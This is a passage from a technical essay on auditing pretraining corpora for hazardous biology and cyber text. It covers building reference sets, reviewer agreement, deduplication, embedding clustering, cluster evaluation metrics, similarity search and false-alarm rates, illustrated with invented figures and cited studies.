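An auditor might begin with the forget papers, which are available to researchers who apply for access, and have specialists add documents that fit the written definition. Some of these should be documents that the developer's filter did not remove and was not trained on. If the developer built its filter from the WMDP papers, testing with the same papers would make the filter look better than it is. Collecting only documents that the filter removed would tune the search to find what the filter could already catch. Specialists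 should look for existing documents rather than write new hazardous ones.

For every group of hazardous documents, the auditor needs near misses, which are harmless documents on the same subject and in the same format. For a paper on how a virus changes, a near miss could be a report on a vaccine trial or on disease surveillance. Harmless documents that filters wrongly remove are a good source. Examples from O'Brien and colleagues include a commentary on lung transplant rejection and a forum question about sequencing single cells. Filters also remove hazardous text, so someone has to read the removed documents before labelling any of them harmless.

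The reference set should cover the languages and formats in the corpus, including any forum posts, slides, code and scanned text. O'Brien and colleagues trained their classifier only on English, and they suspect that this caused some of its mistakes on translation exercises. For example, it mistakenly removed a list of sentences to translate into French, one of which was about drought monitoring. Translating the English examples is an easy first step, but documents originally written in the other language are better because they use the terms that specialists use in that language.

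Two reviewers should then label the same documents without seeing each other's answers. Simple agreement can be misleading when few documents are hazardous, so a common measure is Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

where *p*ₒ is the share of documents on which the reviewers agree and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each one says "hazardous". Suppose they label 200 documents and each marks 20 as hazardous, but only 10 are the same. They agree on 180 of the 200, or 90%. By chance they would agree on 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9, or 82%. Kappa is therefore 0.08/0.18, or about 0.44. A kappa of 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 no better than chance, so 0.44 is poor for a definition that has to support a count. The reviewers should discuss the 20 disputed documents, reword the definition, and try again on new ones. It also helps if they mark the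 passage that decided each label.

The auditor should split the reference set into a tuning part and a test part before tuning anything, and keep the test part away from the developer and from whoever designs the search. Related documents must go in the same part, such as a paper, its preprint, its translations and a press release about it, or all the cyber material about one CVE record. Software that looks for shared wording will miss some of these links. Ovadia and colleagues discarded training examples that shared any run of 13 words with their benchmarks, but they warn that this method misses paraphrases. Recording each document's source from the start is safer.

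The finished set gathers labeled hazardous text in one place, so it needs better protection than the web pages it came from. Bloomfield and colleagues recommend trusted research environments for the most sensitive biological data. Approved users run their code on an isolated system that holds the data, and only checked results leave it. OpenSAFELY, a platform for research on English health records, already works this way. Bloomfield and colleagues also advise storing derived features such as embeddings in place of raw data where possible. An audit could use embeddings for daily searches and open the original texts only when reviewers need to settle a label. The embeddings still need protection, because they reveal something about the text and anyone who had them could search the web for similar documents.

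## Dividing a corpus into domains and judging the division

An auditor with a definition of hazardous content and reference documents still has to decide where in the corpus to look. Dividing the corpus into domains lets people read a few thousand documents from the domains most likely to contain such content, instead of sampling from the whole corpus. The usual procedure is to remove duplicates, cut long documents into pieces, compute an embedding for each piece, cluster the embeddings, and name the clusters.

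### Removing duplicates and cutting up long documents

Web crawlers save the same text many times. *CuraWeb* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes an English corpus built from twelve years of Common Crawl. Deleting exact copies reduced the initial 184.9 billion documents to 41.4 billion. After filtering for quality, the team looked for near-copies by comparing short runs of words, which reduced 23.3 billion documents to about 8 billion. Comparing embeddings then removed 19% of the remaining documents.

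Removing exact copies is safe for an audit if the auditor records how many there were. A hazardous page that survives in 500 copies is a worse failure than one that survives once, because the model trains on it 500 times. Removing documents because their embeddings are similar is much riskier. Li and colleagues found a false positive rate of 37.5% even among pairs with a cosine similarity of 0.99 or more, and 85% for pairs between 0.90 and 0.92. They reduced these errors by requiring several close matches before deleting a document, but 28% remained in the top range.

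Many of the pages targeted for removal came from templates, such as tax calculator pages that differ only in their numbers. In a laboratory protocol, however, the numbers may determine whether a version is hazardous or useless. An auditor should therefore group similar documents for convenience but keep all of them searchable.

The embedding model that Wettig and colleagues used can process 8,192 tokens at a time, so the end of a longer document would have no effect on its embedding. Even in a shorter document, a hazardous passage can have little effect on the embedding. Suppose a report has 20 pieces, of which 19 are about farming and share the embedding *a*, and one is hazardous and has the embedding *h*, where *a* and *h* are perpendicular and have length 1. If the report's embedding is the average of its pieces, its cosine with *h* is 1/√(19² + 1), or about 0.05, and a search for text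 near *h* would miss it. If the hazardous piece were embedded separately, its cosine with *h* would be 1.

The pieces should overlap a little so that a cut doesn't split a passage in two. Each piece also needs a record of its source document, because the developer's claim and the auditor's counts usually refer to documents.

### How *k*-means works and what it costs

*k*-means looks for *k* centres that make the total squared distance between the embeddings and their centres as small as possible:

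$$J=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lVert x_i-\mu_{c(i)}\rVert^2$$

Here *x*ᵢ is an embedding, *c*(*i*) is the number of its cluster, and *μ* is that cluster's centre. In symbols, the two alternating steps of assigning documents and moving centres are

$$c(i)\leftarrow\arg\min_{j}\lVert x_i-\mu_j\rVert^2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mu_j\leftarrow\frac{1}{|C_j|}\sum_{i\in C_j}x_i$$

where *C*ⱼ is the set of embeddings in cluster *j*. Neither step can increase *J*, so the process eventually settles, though not always on the best division.

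With *k* = 2 and four points at the corners of a wide rectangle, (0, 0), (0, 1), (4, 0) and (4, 1), the best division pairs the two left-hand points and the two right-hand points, which gives *J* = 1. But if the centres start at (2, 0) and (2, 1), the algorithm pairs the two bottom points and the two top points, which gives *J* = 16, and neither step changes anything after that. Practitioners therefore usually run *k*-means from several starting positions and keep the result with the lowest *J*.

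If all the embeddings have length 1, the squared distance between two of them, *a* and *b*, is 2 − 2cos(*a*, *b*), so the nearest embedding is also the one with the highest cosine similarity. *DAiSy* (2026), a method for choosing training data, uses a version of *k*-means designed for this case. It fits 16 centres to a sample of 2 million web documents and then assigns every document in the corpus to its nearest centre.

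Fitting the centres to a sample saves a lot of computation, but rare subjects may not get their own centre. A random sample of 2 million documents from the invented corpus would include about 20 of the 4,000 hazardous ones. With 10,000 clusters, each centre would be the average of about 200 sampled documents, so those 20 would probably end up in a larger cluster of ordinary biology. The auditor can reduce this problem by sampling more heavily from subjects near the definition.

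The storage and computation are manageable. At 4 bytes per number, 400 million vectors of 768 numbers take up about 1.2 terabytes. One pass of *k*-means with 10,000 clusters compares every vector with every centre, which takes 400 million × 10,000 × 768, or about 3 × 10¹⁵, multiplications. A processor that sustained 10¹⁴ multiplications a second would finish the pass in about half a minute. Cutting each document into three pieces would triple the storage and the time.

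Computing the embeddings takes far more computation than clustering them. By the rule of thumb of two operations per parameter for each token, an embedding model with 140 million parameters would need about 1.3 × 10²⁰ operations for 400 million documents of 1,200 tokens each, more than 20,000 times as many as one *k*-means pass. Once the auditor has the embeddings, trying several numbers of clusters adds little computation.

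### Clusters within clusters

Hierarchical *k*-means reduces the computation needed to form many clusters. An auditor could divide the corpus into 100 clusters and then divide each of those into 100 smaller ones. Each vector would then need 200 comparisons per pass instead of 10,000. However, a document near the border between two large clusters can't move to a small cluster on the other side, even if that cluster fits it better.

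One can also build the hierarchy from the bottom up. *MarineSet* (2026), a collection of underwater sound recordings, starts with 6,000 clusters and then groups their centres into 400, those into 40, and those into 10. Ordinary *k*-means puts many centres where there are many documents, because that reduces *J* most. Grouping the centres gives rare subjects more weight, because a centre that represents 100 documents counts as much as one that represents 100,000. *Reference-Guided Data Curation for 3D Medical Vision-Language Pretraining* (2026) describes the aim as an approximately uniform spread over the data. An auditor who samples evenly from the top of such a hierarchy should therefore see unusual subjects more often than one who samples documents at random.

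*HERMES* (Qiao, Min and colleagues, 2026) sorts about 50 million documents into a finer hierarchy for text. After a learned adjustment to the embeddings, it matches each one to the closest of 256 centres, subtracts that centre, and matches the remainder to another list of 256. It then subtracts and matches once more, so every document gets a code of three numbers. The first number alone gives 256 groups, the first two give 65,408, and all three give 129,955. One group about music, for example, splits into classic rock, hip-hop, gospel and other kinds. An auditor could start with a broad group on biomedicine and move to narrower ones without clustering the corpus again.

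Qiao and colleagues also compared five ways of dividing documents into 256 groups, three of them versions of *k*-means. The average cosine between a document and the centre of its group differed by less than 0.003 between methods. This suggests that the choice of algorithm isn't the auditor's main worry, although the average mostly reflects ordinary documents and would hardly change if a method handled a few thousand rare ones badly.

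### Leaving outliers ungrouped

*k*-means puts every document in a cluster, even if it barely resembles the others there, whereas density-based clustering groups only the documents in crowded regions. *Incremental Self-training for Semi-supervised Learning* (2024) notes that DBSCAN, an early density-based method, finds clusters of any shape and handles outliers well.

HDBSCAN, its hierarchical successor, begins by measuring how isolated each document is. Let *d*ₘ(*a*) be the distance from document *a* to its *m*-th nearest neighbour. HDBSCAN then replaces the ordinary distance *d* between two documents with

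$$d^{*}(a,b)=\max\{\,d_m(a),\;d_m(b),\;d(a,b)\,\}$$

which keeps an isolated document far from everything, even its closest neighbour. The algorithm links all documents within a certain distance of each other and gradually lowers that distance, so that large groups break up. It keeps the groups that hold together longest and leaves the remaining documents ungrouped.

Those outliers could matter a great deal, since they might include a protocol unlike anything else in the corpus. But they may also make up a large share of the corpus and have no common subject, which makes them hard to search. HDBSCAN's computation also grows quickly with the number of documents. A corpus of 400 million documents has about 8 × 10¹⁶ pairs, while a cluster of 40,000 has only 800 million. Approximate methods avoid comparing every pair, but HDBSCAN is still easier to use within a single cluster.

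### Naming the clusters

A person can name 24 clusters by hand, but naming 10,000 would take too long. The survey *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026) describes a pipeline in which a language model names the clusters and merges similar names, and a classifier then learns to apply the names to the full dataset. *HERCULES* (Petnehazi, 2025) uses a language model to summarise clusters at every level of a hierarchy.

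Names added after clustering can be poor. *CLUSTERFUSION* (Xu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) tested such names on 406 YouTube comments about OpenAI's coding tool Codex, which people had sorted into 26 categories. It measured the cosine similarity between the embeddings of each cluster's name and the matching human category. The embedding-based methods scored between 0.27 and 0.29, while a method in which a language model first defined the topics and then sorted the comments into them scored 0.52. Web pages contain more text than comments, so names for clusters of pages may be better.

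Some clusters have no good name. In an example from *GEM* (2026), *k*-means grouped an abstract on endoscopic surgery with a news article about sunscreen because both used general medical vocabulary.

Even an accurate cluster name can mislead an auditor. "Microbiology teaching materials" might correctly describe 39,900 documents in a cluster of 40,000 and give no hint that the other 100 are hazardous. Auditors can use names to decide which clusters to open first, but they shouldn't use them to rule any out. Giving the naming model some documents from the edge of the cluster also helps, because unusual text is more likely to be there.

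### Using a fixed list of categories

One can also write a list of categories and train a classifier to apply it, instead of looking for groups in the data. Wettig and colleagues did this in WebOrganizer, which has 24 topics and 24 formats, such as academic writing, tutorials and question-and-answer forums. They drafted the categories from existing web directories, had Llama 3.1 405B label sample pages, and revised the categories that caused confusion. For instance, they merged comment sections with discussion forums because models had trouble telling them apart.

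Labelling a whole web corpus with the large Llama model would cost too much, so the researchers trained a classifier with 140 million parameters to imitate it. They trained it first on a million labels from a smaller Llama model, then on 80,000 from the large one. They then used the classifier to label their whole corpus of 200 billion tokens.

Each page has both a topic and a format, so there are 576 possible combinations. An auditor could use them to separate academic writing about health from news about health, which is hard to do with clusters. *LinMix* (2026), which uses the same corpus to study training mixtures, keeps only the 288 largest combinations, which cover 94% of the text. An auditor should keep the 288 smallest as well, because they would hold 24 million documents if the invented corpus had the same proportions.

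Developers may already have labels like these. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes classifiers that divided 97 billion web documents into mathematics, code, STEM, other English text and non-English text. Each document went into the first technical domain whose threshold it passed, in the order mathematics, code, STEM. A page of code for analysing viral genomes might therefore be under code, and an auditor who searched only the STEM domain for dangerous biology would miss it. Beam's developers also built topic and format classifiers modelled on WebOrganizer and used them when choosing training examples for a quality filter.

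Twenty-four topics are too few to isolate a subject like virology. *ESSENTIAL-WEB V1.0* (2025), a dataset of 23.6 billion documents from Essential AI, uses finer subject codes that resemble Dewey Decimal numbers, in which 5 is science, 51 is mathematics and 512 is algebra. A model with 500 million parameters assigned the codes after training on labels from Qwen2.5-32B, a larger open-weight model. Assigning them took about 90,000 GPU-hours. At the same rate, 400 million documents would take about 1,500.

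The finer codes are less reliable. Essential AI compared the small model's labels with those of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 2,017 random documents. Agreement, measured with a variant of Cohen's kappa, was 0.88 for the first digit of the code, 0.81 for two digits and 0.63 for three. An auditor looking for a narrow subject should therefore search the neighbouring codes too.

### Testing the categories on known websites

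Essential AI also tested whether subject codes could find most of the pages on a subject. It chose 30 websites about programming and 42 about mathematics that people had judged to be at least 90% on topic. It then counted how many pages from those sites each filter found in a sample of about 104 million web documents. For comparison, it trained simple fastText classifiers on good examples of code and mathematics.

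| Pages sought | Filter | Share found | Share of sample kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Two subject codes | 96.5% | 7.5% |
| Code | Two subject codes and page type | 94.9% | 4.8% |
| Code | fastText | 25.2% | 6.4% |
| Mathematics | One subject code | 98.0% | 0.5% |
| Mathematics | fastText, higher threshold | 74.6% | 3.8% |
| Mathematics | fastText, lower threshold | 98.5% | 47.9% |

The two subject codes for code pages, computer science and software engineering, together found 96.5% of those pages while discarding 92.5% of the sample. These results used labels from the larger Qwen model, but the small one did about as well on a new sample, finding 97.1% of the code pages and 97.6% of the mathematics pages.

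An auditor would welcome such results for biology, but hazardous text is likely to be harder to find. A programming website is full of pages that are obviously about programming, while a hazardous passage might be in a history article, a forum thread or a patent. A test based on specialist sites wouldn't show whether the codes find hazardous passages in those places. The fastText classifiers were also deliberately basic, so the gap between the methods may be smaller in practice.

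The test's design is still worth copying because it reports both the share found and the share of the corpus kept. Either figure alone would be misleading. For example, a filter could find everything by keeping the whole corpus.

The main weakness of a fixed list is that it contains only the categories somebody thought of. Clusters can reveal a group that nobody expected, such as thousands of pages from one supplier of laboratory equipment. Li and colleagues used a classifier to sort documents into 105 categories and separately divided 6.4 billion documents into about 49,000 clusters, averaging roughly 130,000 documents each. They did this to choose varied, high-quality training data, so their results don't show whether hazardous text is concentrated in a few clusters.

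### Purity, mutual information and homogeneity

Researchers often judge a division by comparing it with known classes, such as subjects that people have assigned. The simplest measure is purity, the share of documents that belong to the most common class in their cluster:

$$\text{purity}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k}\max_{j}\,n_{kj}$$

Here *n* is the number of documents and *n*ₖⱼ is the number in cluster *k* that belong to class *j*.

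Other measures use entropy, which expresses how uncertain one is about a random document's class *T* or cluster *C*. For the class,

$$H(T)=-\sum_{t}p(t)\log p(t)$$

The mutual information *I*(*C*; *T*) is the amount by which knowing the cluster reduces uncertainty about the class. Normalised mutual information (NMI) and homogeneity put it on a scale from 0 to 1:

$$\text{NMI}=\frac{2\,I(C;T)}{H(C)+H(T)},\qquad \text{homogeneity}=\frac{I(C;T)}{H(T)}$$

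Suppose half of a collection is biology and half is cooking, and each subject fills two of four equal clusters. Purity and homogeneity are both 1, because no cluster mixes subjects. With logarithms to base 2, *H*(*T*) is 1, *H*(*C*) is 2 and *I* is 1, so NMI is 2/3. NMI is lower because it also penalises splitting a subject between clusters, which hardly matters to an auditor who can inspect both clusters.

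Wettig and colleagues used normalized mutual information (NMI) to compare their 24 *k*-means clusters with their topics and formats. NMI was about 0.46 for topic but only 0.13 for format, so the clusters match topic more closely than format. A laboratory protocol and a news story about the same virus may therefore be in the same cluster, which makes the protocol harder to find.

With 576 clusters, both figures stayed within 0.03 of these values. NMI can stay flat even when finer clusters separate topics and formats better, because it also divides by the entropy of the clusters, which grows with their number. If all the topics, formats and clusters were of equal size, moving from 24 to 576 clusters at the same NMI would raise homogeneity by half, from 0.46 to 0.69 for topic and from 0.13 to about 0.20 for format. The real sizes are unequal, so these numbers are rough, but they suggest that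 finer clusters separate topics better and still do little to separate formats.

All three measures can score a division too highly when there are many clusters and few labelled documents. If 2,000 reference documents fell at random into 10,000 clusters, about 82% would be the only one in their cluster, so purity would be at least 82% even though the clusters were meaningless. *The Impact of Random Models on Clustering Similarity* (2017) notes that NMI tends to favour divisions with more clusters. *FastAMI* (2023) describes the usual correction, which subtracts the mutual information expected after shuffling the documents among clusters of the same sizes. It warns that some bias towards more clusters remains when the comparison is with fixed classes. Jerdee, Kirkley and Newman (2023), in *Normalized mutual information is a biased measure for classification and community detection*, found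 that the bias in NMI significantly changed which algorithm looked best in tests on networks.

### Why a pure cluster can still be dangerous

Purity is especially unhelpful for rare text. Take a cluster of 40,000 biology pages, 100 of which are hazardous. If the classes are "hazardous" and "harmless", its purity is 99.75%. If the classes are subjects, it is 100%, because the hazardous pages are biology too. Someone who read 50 random pages from this cluster would find at least one hazardous page with a probability of

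$$1-0.9975^{50}\approx 0.12$$

or about 12%. It would take about 1,200 pages to raise the chance to 95%.

Purity also doesn't show whether the division has concentrated the hazardous text. As long as most documents in every cluster are harmless, purity is 1 minus the prevalence of hazardous documents. In the invented corpus this is 99.999%, the same as if the corpus had not been divided. Homogeneity does change with concentration. It is 0 for the undivided corpus and about 0.44 if 40 clusters of 40,000 documents each contain 100 of the hazardous ones. But the auditor would have to know where the hazardous documents are to calculate it.

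### Choosing the number of clusters

More clusters can make hazardous text easier to find. If all 4,000 hazardous documents were in one cluster of average size, they would make up about 1 in 4,200 of its documents with 24 clusters, 1 in 174 with 576 and 1 in 10 with 10,000. But the hazardous documents are unlikely to stay together as the clusters get smaller. With 10,000 clusters, virus research might be in one, toxins in another and translated material in several more.

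Standard rules for choosing the number give little help. *SemiAdapt-Instruct* (2026) applies two of them to a collection of instructions for training language models. One rule looks for the point after which extra clusters reduce *J* only slowly, which was 17. The other is the silhouette score, which for each document is

$$s=\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

where *a* is its average distance to the rest of its own cluster and *b* its average distance to the nearest other cluster. A score of 1 means clear separation, and 0 means that the document is on a border. The silhouette score also favoured 17 clusters, but with an average of only 0.029, and a further index favoured 14. The paper attributes the low score to overlap in the data. Web text probably overlaps as well, since medicine shades into biology and biology into chemistry, so there may be no natural number to find.

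Very small clusters also cause problems. Qiao and colleagues trained models on the highest-quality 30% of documents in each cluster. With about 65,000 clusters, this improved average test accuracy by 2.5 percentage points over sampling the clusters evenly. In a similar comparison with about 130,000 clusters, the improvement was 0.02 points. The median cluster had shrunk from 2,271 documents to 429, and Qiao and colleagues suggest that quality rankings within such small clusters were less useful. Each result came from a single training run. An auditor with only a few hundred reference documents would have a similar difficulty, because most small clusters would contain none of them.

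A better way to judge a division is to measure how much of the corpus the auditor has to open to cover most of the known hazardous text. The calculation needs reference documents that played no part in making or ranking the clusters:

1. Assign all the hazardous reference documents to their nearest clusters.
2. Rank the clusters by the number of tuning documents they contain, divided by their size.
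3. Go down the ranking until the clusters contain 95% of the held-back documents.
4. Report the number of clusters and the number of corpus documents in them.

If *h*ⱼ is the number of held-back documents in the *j*-th cluster of the ranking and *H* is their total, the number of clusters to open is

$$m_{95}=\min\Big\{m:\sum_{j=1}^{m}h_j\ge 0.95\,H\Big\}$$

The following results, invented for a set of 200 held-back documents, illustrate the choice. Each division has to cover 190 of them.

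| Division | Parts to open | Corpus documents in them |
|---|---|---|
| 24 topics | 2 | 33 million |
| 10,000 clusters | 60 | 2.4 million |
| 100,000 clusters | 900 | 3.6 million |

The auditor would choose 10,000 clusters because that leaves the fewest documents to search. The finest division does worse here because it has too few tuning documents per cluster to rank the clusters well. If the auditor had compared only the number of parts, they would have chosen the 24 topics, which leave far more text to search.

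Repeating the calculation with different starting centres would show how much the result depends on chance. If *m*₉₅ is 60 in one run and 300 in the next, the auditor shouldn't rely on either. Related documents should count once, since five press releases about the same paper will probably fall into the same cluster and make the coverage look better than it is. Even a good result applies only to hazardous text that resembles the reference documents, so the auditor still has to sample the unopened clusters.

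An auditor can't read every document in the chosen clusters. At one document a minute, 2.4 million documents would take one person about 20 years of full-time work, so the auditor also needs a way to search within the clusters.

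## Searching the domains for dangerous biology and cyber material

In the invented corpus, the 60 clusters most likely to contain hazardous text still hold 2.4 million documents. An auditor can search them in rounds, using the finds from each round as queries for the next:

1. Compute embeddings for the reference documents with the same model used for the corpus.
2. Rank the clusters by how many reference documents fall in or near them, relative to their size, and open the highest.
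3. Within those clusters, retrieve the documents closest to the hazardous reference documents.
4. Have a language model label the retrieved documents.
5. Send the documents it flags to experts.
6. Add the finds that experts confirm to the queries, and return to step 3.
7. Stop by a rule written down before the search began.

Step 2 includes nearby clusters because a reference document close to a border between clusters could easily have been assigned to the neighboring one. A simple way to do this is to count each reference document in its five nearest clusters instead of only the nearest.

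*Bioalignment* (2026) describes a similar first pass for a harmless purpose, collecting papers on engineering inspired by biology. The team compared 100 example abstracts with about 3 million abstracts from PubMed and kept the closest matches, which yielded 6,636 usable papers.

An auditor with many reference documents has to decide how to combine each document's similarities to them into one score. Suppose a forum post has a cosine similarity of 0.95 with one of ten reference documents and 0.1 with the other nine, while a general virology review has 0.6 with all ten. The post averages about 0.19, so ranking by average puts the review first. Ranking by the highest similarity puts the post first, which is what the auditor wants.

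Neither ranking learns from the documents that experts reject. Coleman, Chou and colleagues (2020), in *Similarity Search for Efficient Active Learning and Search of Rare Concepts*, tested a loop that does, mainly on images. After each round, they fitted a simple classifier to the embeddings of everything labelled so far:

$$P(\text{target}\mid x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot x+b)}}$$

Here *x* is an embedding, and fitting sets *w* and *b* to separate the target images from the rest. Rejecting an image changes both *w* and *b*, so the next round tends to return fewer images like it.

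Coleman and colleagues started with 5 images of a rare concept and 95 others, labelled 100 more per round, and stopped at 2,000 labels. To save time, they scored only the neighbours of images they had already labelled. In a collection of about 640,000 images, this found 74.2% of the target images after considering 6% of the collection, compared with 74.5% when they scored the whole collection. In both cases, they labelled the images that the classifier scored as most likely to show the concept in each round. Labelling the images with the most uncertain scores, a common way to train a better classifier, found only 57%.

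In a second collection, of 6.8 million images, concepts appeared in as few as 1 in 50,000 images, and both versions found only about 35% of the images of each concept. The labelling budget partly explains this, because the most common concepts had about 6,000 images each and 2,000 labels could cover at most a third of them.

A loop like this can also keep finding more of whatever it started with. Lesci and Vlachos (2024), in *AnchorAL*, discuss the "missed cluster effect", in which a search that starts from one group of rare documents spends its whole budget before it reaches another. They choose a new and varied set of queries from the labelled documents in every round. Each new query is drawn with probability

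$$P(x)=\frac{D(x)^2}{\sum_{x'}D(x')^2}$$

where *D*(*x*) is the distance from document *x* to the nearest query already chosen. A document at distance 0.8 is therefore 16 times as likely to become a query as one at 0.2. If an auditor's first 50 finds all concerned one virus, this rule would still give a lone document about a toxin a good chance of becoming a query.

The simplest stopping rule is to stop after a fixed number of labels, as in the image experiments. Another is to stop after experts have rejected, say, 500 candidates in a row. The auditor should choose the rule in advance, since otherwise they could stop whenever the count looked acceptable. Neither rule shows that the search is complete. A run of 500 rejections means that these queries have stopped finding hazardous text, but a cluster that nobody examined could still contain some.

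### Approximate nearest-neighbour search

An exact search compares each query with every document. Search engines have to answer in milliseconds, so they use an index to compare the query with only a small part of the collection, and they sometimes miss a close match.

Lesci and Vlachos used an index called HNSW (hierarchical navigable small world), which links each document to some of its neighbours. The search starts in a top layer that holds few documents. It repeatedly moves to the linked document closest to the query, and drops to a denser layer when no linked document is closer. The search can end up in the wrong neighbourhood and miss a document that few others link to.

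Coleman and colleagues mostly used locality-sensitive hashing, whose losses are easier to calculate. In its standard form, this method cuts the space with random planes and records which side of each plane an embedding is on. Two embeddings at an angle *θ* are on the same side of a random plane with probability 1 − *θ*/π. The index puts documents in the same bucket if they agree on all of *b* planes, and it repeats this with new planes in *L* separate tables. The chance that a query shares at least one bucket with a given document is

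$$1-\left(1-\left(1-\frac{\theta}{\pi}\right)^{b}\right)^{L}$$

With 16 planes and 20 tables, a query would find a document with a cosine of 0.9 about 83% of the time. The query would also share a bucket with 0.03% of unrelated documents (those at right angles to it), or about 122,000 out of 400 million. Doubling the number of tables would raise the chance of finding the document to 97%, but also double the storage and the number of unrelated documents to compare.

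An auditor may be able to avoid this loss by using exact search. Comparing 1,000 queries with all 400 million embeddings takes about 3 × 10¹⁴ multiplications, which is a few seconds of arithmetic at the speed assumed earlier for clustering. Reading the 1.2 terabytes of embeddings takes longer. The auditor could explore with an approximate index and use exact search for the results they report.

If the corpus is too large for that, the auditor can run both searches on some of the queries and calculate

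$$\text{recall at }k=\frac{|A_k\cap E_k|}{k}$$

where *A*ₖ and *E*ₖ are the *k* documents returned by the approximate and exact searches. The test queries should be hazardous reference documents, because a good average over ordinary documents could hide poor results for unusual ones. The gap of 0.3 percentage points in the image experiment doesn't measure this loss, since it also reflects the decision to score only neighbours of labelled images.

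### False alarms when hazardous text is rare

If 1 in 100,000 documents is hazardous, a labeller that wrongly flags only 0.1% of harmless documents raises about 100 false alarms for every hazardous document. This rarity also makes it harder to collect examples for training a classifier. *A Comparison of Approaches for Imbalanced Classification Problems* (2022) calls random sampling inefficient when relevant documents are rare, because people have to label many irrelevant documents to find a few relevant ones.

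If *π* is the prevalence of hazardous documents, *r* is the labeller's recall and *f* is the share of harmless documents that it wrongly flags, then

$$\text{precision}=\frac{r\pi}{r\pi+f(1-\pi)}$$

The auditor searches likely clusters first because this raises *π*, which improves precision. The table below applies the formula to the invented corpus. It assumes that the labeller catches 90% of hazardous documents and that the 60 clusters hold 3,800 of the 4,000.

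| Documents labelled | Harmless documents wrongly flagged | Hazardous documents flagged | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 400 million | 0.1% | 3,600 | 400,000 | 0.9% |
| 2.4 million in 60 clusters | 0.1% | 3,420 | 2,400 | 59% |
| 2.4 million in 60 clusters | 2% | 3,420 | 48,000 | 7% |

At five minutes a document, one expert working full-time would need about 17 years to check every flag in the first case and 12 weeks in the second. The concentrated search misses 180 hazardous documents that the labeller would otherwise have caught.

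The third case, which would take about two years, may be the most realistic. The chosen clusters contain many near misses, which are harmless documents that resemble dangerous ones. A labeller may often mistake a vaccine paper for a dangerous one, even if it rarely mistakes a recipe for a weapons manual. The auditor should measure the false-alarm rate on near misses from the reference set, not on random web pages. Retrieving the closest documents first also helps, because the labeller doesn't have to process all 2.4 million.

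### Hazardous papers among harmless virology

In biology, most of the hazardous text is likely to be in a few neighbouring clusters, surrounded by legitimate research. Smaller clusters help separate virology from the rest of medicine, and perhaps one family of viruses from another, but not a dangerous paper from a harmless one on the same virus. Beyond a certain point, then, the auditor gains little by dividing further. It is safer to search all the clusters around the subject and rely on the queries and the labeller to tell the papers apart.

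The best queries are probably passages, not whole papers or abstracts. *Beyond Retrieval* (2025) describes an embedding index of about 34 million PubMed abstracts, built because PubMed's keyword search missed relevant articles. Abstracts are good for finding papers on a subject, but they rarely explain how to repeat an experiment. *Bioalignment* used longer parts of papers but deliberately left out the methods sections. An auditor would want to search those sections first, because they are where a reader could learn to do something new.

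The queries should also cover every part of the written definition. A classifier like the one in the image experiments can use the near misses in the reference set as negative examples, so that it doesn't just learn to recognise virology.

### Cyber text in forums, repositories and advisories

Text about cyberattacks comes in many more forms, and the embeddings of a forum post, a program and an official advisory about the same flaw may be far apart. Coleman and colleagues had similar trouble with images, where their method worked better for compact concepts such as "monster truck" than for scattered ones such as "electric blue" or "meal". In the collection with more scattered concepts, retrieving 1,000 neighbours per image instead of 100 recovered most of the accuracy their classifier had lost by not scoring every image.

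An auditor looking for cyber material should open many small clusters instead of a few large ones, because a large cluster of code might group programs by language, with a few attack tools among thousands of harmless scripts. The auditor should also retrieve more neighbours for each query and use separate queries for forum posts, code and advisories. Ranking the small clusters requires enough reference documents of each kind.

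Shared identifiers can reveal related texts whose embeddings are far apart. To keep test questions out of their training data, Ovadia and colleagues matched CVE numbers and the hashes that identify particular changes to a program's code. An auditor could use the same identifiers to expand a search. For example, after experts confirm that a forum post explains how to exploit a CVE, the auditor could search for that CVE's number to find related code and advisories.

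A specialised embedding model might also help. *SecureBERT 2.0* (2025) presents one for cybersecurity, trained to give related texts similar embeddings and to separate unrelated texts that look alike. It also describes cross-encoders, which process a query and a document together. They rank documents more accurately than comparing separate embeddings does, but they need much more computation, so they are practical only for a small set of candidates. An auditor could use a cross-encoder to reorder the retrieved documents before the language model labels them.

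### An audit of harmful text in three web corpora

*Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu, Yenala and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to label 3 million web pages, a million each from Common Crawl and two filtered versions of it, C4 and FineWeb. The labels covered five kinds of harm: hate and violence, ideological harm, sexual content, illegal activities and self-inflicted harm. For each kind, GPT-4o labelled a page "safe", "topical" (such as a news report on the subject) or "toxic" (such as a guide to committing fraud).

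Mendu and colleagues developed the labelling instructions in two steps. They first used a deliberately broad prompt to reduce a million random pages to about 50,000 candidates. They then refined a stricter prompt using 491 pages labelled by two experts, chosen to cover all five harms and include some unrelated pages. The stricter prompt had a precision of 0.87 and a recall of 0.79 for toxic pages.

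This recall gives little information about pages that the broad prompt had already rejected. Mendu and colleagues report that the broad prompt caught all of the roughly 200 harmful pages they tested, but they had found those pages with search engines, so the pages may have been obvious examples. The stricter prompt's recall also fell with other models, to 0.55 with Gemini 2 Flash and 0.23 with Gemma 2 27B, so an auditor who changes the labelling model should test the prompt again.

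The stricter prompt labelled 4.1% of the Common Crawl pages toxic, 2.1% of C4 and 3.9% of FineWeb. Pages labelled toxic that were about illegal activities, a category that includes hacking, made up 0.7% to 0.9% of each corpus. Some of these labels must be false alarms. If the prompt wrongly flagged 1% of harmless pages, those errors would account for about a quarter of the pages labelled toxic in Common Crawl.

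Mendu and colleagues then trained HarmFormer, a much smaller model, on the prompt's labels. Its recall was 0.81, but they measured this against the prompt's labels, not the experts', so HarmFormer may repeat the prompt's mistakes.

The three-way labels would help with near misses, but an auditor would have to redefine them because the taxonomy has no category for biological weapons and separates topical from toxic pages largely by intent. A carefully written paper containing a dangerous method could count as topical, and Mendu and colleagues recommend keeping topical pages.

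### An agent that was not told what to look for

Šuppa, Vykopal and Kopčan (2026), in *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?*, tested a search with no reference documents. They gave Claude Sonnet 5 read-only tools for exploring the Slovak part of FineWeb2, a multilingual web corpus. They asked it to find systematic defects in the 26.5 million documents but didn't tell it which kinds to look for. It could count and group documents freely but read at most 300 per run. For each defect, it had to write a rule that selects the affected documents across the whole corpus.

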